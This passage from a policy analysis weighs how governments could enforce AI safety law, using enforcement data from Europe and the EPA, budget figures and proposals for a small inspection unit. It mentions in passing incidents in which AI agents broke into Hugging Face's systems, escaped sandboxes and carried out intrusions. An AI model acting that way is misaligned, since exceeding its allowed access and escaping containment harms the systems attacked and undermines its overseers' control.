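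Rohrer reported that the Florida investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026, when Uthmeier called for new laws. *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* (Espy, 2026) describes a proposal to punish corporations when their chatbots "engage in crimes". The proposal suggests that Uthmeier sees gaps in current law, although he may simply want a stronger law for the future.

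French prosecutors began investigating Elon Musk's social network X over alleged manipulation of its algorithms and fraudulent extraction of data. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the case has grown to include suspected complicity in distributing child sexual abuse images and the creation of sexual deepfakes by X's chatbot, Grok. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. On 7 May the prosecutor's office announced that investigating judges had taken over the case. It asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies under formal investigation, a step that comes before any decision to hold a trial. If Musk and Yaccarino ignore a summons, the judges can issue a warrant with the same effect. Musk has denied the initial accusations and called the investigation politically motivated.

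The request still seemed to be pending in late August. Noude (2026, *Elon Musk*) reported that Johanna Brousse, who heads the Paris prosecutors' cybercrime section, was calling in a book due out on 2 September for Musk's formal investigation.

French law makes a company liable for crimes that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf, so the prosecutors face a problem similar to the one in English law. They may find it easier to prove knowledge than in the Hugging Face case, where OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only afterwards. Grok was a public product, and if executives kept a feature running after they learned that people were using it to make illegal images, the dates of the complaints and of the executives' decisions would be strong evidence.

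## Whether enforcement agencies could carry the cases

Suppose an agency's yearly budget covers either five prosecutions or fifty fines, and companies commit 500 violations a year. Each violation then carries a 1 percent chance of prosecution or a 10 percent chance of a fine. If the fine is $1 million, the expected sanction is $100,000. To match that, a criminal sanction would have to cost the company $10 million, or $12.5 million if prosecutors lose one case in five.

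The result depends on fines being cheap to impose, and a rich company can make them expensive by contesting every one. If appeals raise the cost of a fine to half that of a prosecution, the agency can impose only ten fines, and a criminal sanction of $2 million would deter as much as the fines. The example also assumes far more violations than the agency can handle, which is true of pollution but may not be true of a handful of frontier developers.

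### What four European systems did with violations

Faure and Svatikova, who made the economic case for adding fines to criminal law, compared enforcement records from four places. Flanders, like England and Wales, relied mainly on criminal law until about 2009, while Germany and the Netherlands also used administrative sanctions widely.

| Place and period | Cases counted | Prosecution | Other outcomes |
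|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders, 1998–2004 | Violations that inspectors reported to prosecutors | 7% | Prosecutors dropped 64% and settled 29% for a payment |
| England and Wales, 2000–07 | All pollution incidents | 3% | Formal cautions in 1.3%, official notices in 1.6% |
| Netherlands, 1999–2007 | Violations that inspectors observed | Inspectors reported 23.5% to prosecutors, who took only some to court | Administrative action in 39.8%, about half of it warnings |
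| Germany, study published in 1997 | Cases before prosecutors | 7.9% | Prosecutors imposed fines in 16% and dropped the rest, some on conditions |
| Germany, same study | Cases before administrative authorities | None | Fines in 53%, warnings in 8% |

Flemish inspectors visited about a fifth of firms each year, and a firm that broke the law had roughly a 1 percent chance of being inspected and then prosecuted. Courts in the Ghent area imposed an average fine of about €5,000 in the 1990s, so the expected fine was about €50. The average settlement was only €260.

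English prosecutors seem to have concentrated on the worst cases. Faure and Svatikova put the prosecution rate for serious incidents at 63 percent, but that is probably too high because they divided all prosecutions by the number of serious incidents, which assumes that no minor incidents were prosecuted. For 2004, this method gives a rate of 62 percent, although the regulator had identified the offender in only 61 percent of major incidents.

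In the German comparison, the administrative authorities punished most violators and prosecutors took few to court. This is weaker support for administrative fines than it seems, because the authorities mostly handled less serious violations, and the fines prosecutors and courts obtained were larger on average. Criminal fines were also larger in Belgium in the mid-2000s, where the average for a company in Ghent was €14,569 at first instance, about three times the average administrative fine of €4,477 in Brussels.

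These records suggest only that where criminal law is almost the only tool, most known violations lead to no sanction or a trivial one. Faure and Svatikova acknowledge that the four datasets are not comparable, that they had no figures on enforcement costs, and that they could not test whether any system made companies obey the law.

Faure and Svatikova also cite a finding from Flanders that firms penalized in one period were more likely to break the law in the next. They infer that the firms had feared a harsher penalty and learned how little a violation cost. The fined firms may have been persistent offenders, but the finding is still a reason to worry about capped fines, because a developer that receives its first $1 million penalty could draw the same lesson.

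### How the EPA chooses a route

Under American pollution law, the EPA can impose an administrative penalty, ask the Justice Department to sue, or investigate a crime and refer it to prosecutors. In *Enforcement of Pollution Laws and Regulations*, Firestone examined how the agency chose among these options, using a random sample of 325 cases that began between October 1989 and September 1997 under the three main laws on air, water and waste. Of all the cases he drew the sample from, about 74 percent were administrative, 17 percent were civil suits and 9 percent were criminal.

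The EPA's choice between criminal, civil and administrative enforcement mostly followed the seriousness of the conduct. Firestone coded a violator as culpable if it had, for example, dumped waste secretly, falsified records, tampered with a monitor or carried on after an order to stop. Culpability best separated criminal cases from civil ones. The toxicity of the pollutant mattered more to whether the EPA went to civil court or imposed a penalty itself. None of the paperwork cases was criminal. The EPA handled 98 percent of them administratively, along with just over half of the cases in which pollutants had escaped. Local unemployment and the political makeup of Congress had little influence on whether a case became criminal.

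Firestone found that, even after allowing for the harm involved, a small firm was twice as likely as one of the 500 largest to face criminal sanctions. Medium-sized firms fared about the same as small ones. He suspects practical reasons, including the difficulty of proving that anyone in a large organisation knew about a violation and the ability of large firms to defend themselves. Both reasons also apply to frontier AI developers.

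The exception was water pollution, where firm size made no clear difference. Water permits set precise limits and require holders to report their discharges every month. Firestone thinks this makes knowing violations by large firms easier to discover and prove. An AI law that required developers to record each time a model escaped its sandbox, and who was told about it, might help prosecutors in the same way.

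Firestone's sample includes only cases in which the EPA sought a penalty, so it can't show which violations the agency ignored. Within the sample, civil suits took at least 50% longer to resolve than either administrative or criminal cases, so civil court is not a quick middle option between the two. The criminal cases were probably quick because much of the investigation came before the charge and most defendants pleaded guilty.

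American AI statutes rely on civil suits, the slowest of the three routes. Congress gave the EPA cheaper tools that AI regulators could copy. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act let the agency issue "field citations" of up to $5,000 a day for minor violations, like traffic tickets. When Firestone wrote, the act generally capped the EPA's ordinary administrative penalties at $200,000, and the agency went to court when it wanted more.

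### The scale of American criminal enforcement

The EPA has more experience of criminal enforcement than any AI regulator will have for decades, yet its programme is small. In 1990, Congress required the agency to have at least 200 criminal investigators. The advocacy group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) has tracked the number since, mostly from the agency's own records. PEER's *EPA Criminal Investigations Sag Under Obama* reports 205 in 2003, and its *EPA Criminal Pollution Enforcement Withering Away* reports 147 in 2017. NASP, a safety training organisation, gives the most recent count, 161 in the early 2020s.

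The case numbers come from the EPA's *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026).

| Fiscal year | Criminal cases opened | Defendants charged | Administrative penalty orders | Civil court cases concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 170 | 183 | 1,369 | 104 |
| 2019 | 170 | 142 | 921 | 102 |
| 2022 | 118 | 114 | 870 | 73 |
| 2025 | 187 | 156 | 1,107 | 49 |

The EPA has about 160 investigators and opens roughly one criminal case per investigator per year. In fiscal year 2019 it sent 190 cases to the Justice Department, which filed only 75 prosecutions and won 60 convictions, according to Syracuse University figures in Fortune (2019). The EPA can't prosecute cases itself, as *EPA's Criminal Prosecution and Punishment of Environmental Crimes* (Ozymy and Jarrell, 2020) points out, and both agencies have strong reasons to avoid a trial. Of the 4,402 defendants in the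 paper's 1983 to 2019 data, only 1,089 were companies, or about 29 a year nationwide.

The apparent recovery in the 2025 figures partly reflects earlier work. Myskow and Sorg (2026), in *Trump's EPA Claims Strong Enforcement, But Data Tells a Different Story*, reported that the courts dealt with 61 EPA criminal cases that year and that three-quarters of them began before President Trump's second term. Outsiders can't easily check the rest, because the EPA has stopped publishing data on individual criminal cases, according to EDGI, a research group that monitors federal environmental data.

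The EPA's budget figures give a rough idea of what each route costs, which Faure and Svatikova could not find out. The agency spent $61.8 million on criminal enforcement and $197.9 million on civil enforcement in fiscal year 2025, according to the main environmental programmes account in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Justification of Appropriation Estimates for the Committee on Appropriations* (2026). That is about $1 million for each of the 61 criminal cases. Civil enforcement cost about $171,000 for each penalty order or court case, or $93,000 if compliance orders are included. A criminal case therefore costs between six and eleven times as much as a civil one, so the tenfold difference in the opening example is plausible. This is a crude estimate because it omits the Justice Department's lawyers and because cases run over several years.

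If criminal fines are only about three times as large as administrative ones, as in the Belgian figures, a regulator gets more deterrence from fines than a prosecutor does for the same money. That comparison leaves out prison and the shame of a trial, which are the main reasons for prosecuting anyone.

A single large case can also be worth far more than the average. Hino Motors, a Japanese truck maker, falsified emissions data for years and pleaded guilty to a criminal conspiracy. In March 2025 a court imposed a criminal fine of more than $521 million, which was most of the $602 million in fines, restitution and other court-ordered relief that the EPA's criminal programme obtained that year. A small staff of prosecutors can therefore take on a big company, at least when the company has falsified data and is willing to settle.

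Funding for such work is unreliable. Congress provided $83 million for EPA criminal enforcement in fiscal year 2026, and the administration has asked for $29.8 million for 2027, a cut of 64 percent. At $1 million a case, the 2027 request would pay for about 30 cases. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN FY27 EPA Appropriations Letter* (2026) gives somewhat higher totals for both years, presumably because it includes other accounts, and warns that the cuts would weaken deterrence.

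Civil enforcement in court has shrunk even faster. The federal government filed 16 suits against polluters in 2025, down from 67 in 2021 and 86 in 2017, according to a watchdog report described by Reilly (2026) in *Watchdog*. The Justice Department section that brings these suits has lost half its staff to departures and transfers, according to PEER's *DOJ's environmental enforcement has collapsed in the second Trump administration*. An AI law that uses civil penalties instead of prosecution is still vulnerable to the same decline if a government lawyer has to file every case.

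Workplace deaths lead to prosecution even more rarely. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, an employer commits a crime if it wilfully breaks a safety standard and a worker dies as a result. The maximum sentence for a first offence is six months in prison. Unions count little more than a hundred prosecutions since 1970, or about two a year, while about 5,000 American workers die of injuries on the job each year. Prosecutions are rare partly because most of those deaths don't involve a wilful violation, and partly because a federal prosecutor with a full caseload has little reason to spend two years on a misdemeanour with such a short sentence. In 2015 the Justice Department began encouraging prosecutors to look for environmental felonies in the same cases, because those carry longer sentences.

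### Who would bring an AI case now

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest powers over developers. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents and any other information it needs, which could include an agent's logs. It can test a model through a software interface, ask for the source code and appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can fine a developer that refuses, but neither it nor the office can prosecute anyone. These enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026, so there is little record of how the office uses them. The Commission has said the office has more than 125 staff, but they include lawyers, economists and people who promote European AI, so the number who could reconstruct how an agent escaped is much smaller.

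California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has several thousand employees, whose work ranges from criminal appeals to consumer fraud. He can subpoena documents and question witnesses, and now that he has sued OpenAI, he can use the court's power to compel evidence. Subpoenas can be slow to produce evidence, as his complaints about OpenAI's response suggest, and SB 53 gives him no separate right to inspect or test a model. The Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, mainly plans for wildfires and earthquakes.

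New York is setting up an office for frontier AI inside its Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. The department has enforced cybersecurity rules on banks since 2017, so it knows how to question a company about its controls. But the state's attorney general, not the new office, will have to sue for the RAISE Act's main penalties.

Federal prosecutors have the strongest tools for collecting evidence. They can obtain a search warrant, and a grand jury can compel documents and testimony before anyone is charged. The FBI and the Justice Department's computer crime lawyers also know how to trace a break-in. But no federal crime clearly covers a developer whose AI agents did something nobody there intended. State officials who have an AI safety statute to enforce can't get a search warrant for a civil violation of it.

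The EPA's investigators find the facts and the Justice Department tries the cases. An AI regulator could similarly preserve the logs and refer the worst cases to the Justice Department. Delay at each step would matter more than in environmental cases, because a developer can replace a model or a test environment within days and lose evidence in the process, as OpenAI did in July.

### Borrowed experts

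Few people outside the developers can investigate a large group of AI agents, so governments will probably borrow those who can. Much of what the public knows about how the agents cooperated in the Hugging Face break-in comes from METR's review, which shows how useful outside investigators can be.

METR depended on OpenAI for access, computing credits and the model that did most of the reading, and a defence lawyer would ask about all three. This doesn't mean that METR was biased, and its report was unflattering to OpenAI. OpenAI would face the same questions if it relied on a METR conclusion in its favour.

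An evaluator also needs developers' cooperation after a case ends. If it helps convict one developer, others may stop giving it access. Never helping prosecutors would preserve that access, but developers would then have no reason to fear its reports. Some evaluators could themselves be under investigation. Irregular ran the tests in both the Anthropic and Meta incidents, so it would be a witness in any case about them and could hardly serve as the government's expert.

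The AI Act partly addresses agencies' dependence on AI developers by requiring members of its scientific panel to be independent of AI providers. An agency can go further by paying for the computing itself, choosing its own tools and requiring experts to disclose recent work for any developer. That would cost more and exclude many of the best-qualified people, since they tend to have worked for one developer or hope to work for another. A government that wants independent experts will probably have to train and pay some of its own.

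### A small unit for a few developers

The best answer to these worries about capacity is that there are few frontier developers. The EPA is responsible for hundreds of thousands of sites, while an AI regulator might oversee only five companies and could station inspectors at each one.

An enforcement unit for the five developers might need only 23 people. If the developers together reported 100 incidents a year and ten needed a proper inquiry, each taking three people two months, the inquiries would occupy the equivalent of five full-time staff. Another eight would work on criminal investigations, one at a time, and ten would be inspectors, two for each company. At $350,000 per person for pay, computing and other costs, the unit would cost about $8 million a year, less than a tenth of what Congress gave the EPA for criminal enforcement in 2026.

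Having so few companies also changes the arithmetic in the opening example. If the unit can bring five cases a year and only four serious violations are discovered, it can prosecute all four. It no longer has to choose a fine just because a fine takes fewer resources than a prosecution. Whether a developer is punished then depends mainly on whether anyone finds the violation, which is a reason to spend the money on inspectors first.

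However, the incidents won't be evenly spaced. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed intrusions within about three weeks. Three criminal investigations at once would need 24 people, more than the hypothetical unit has. The regulator would have to choose one case, borrow staff from other agencies or settle quickly.

Each case would also be harder than the average EPA case. Firestone found that the EPA settled most of its cases, and a budget based on settlements would be too small if a defendant refused to settle. A developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford to fight a case for years, and it would have reason to if it could lose government contracts after a conviction. It could also hire away the three or four people in the unit who understand the evidence.

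A small unit's budget is also easy to cut. The proposed cut to the EPA's criminal budget would take effect within one year, while the agency's larger cases take several. New York's bank regulator avoids some of this risk by charging banks for the cost of supervising them. AI developers could fund a unit the same way, since five of the world's richest companies could easily pay $8 million a year between them. Legislators would need to fix the fee by law so that a developer under investigation could not bargain over it.
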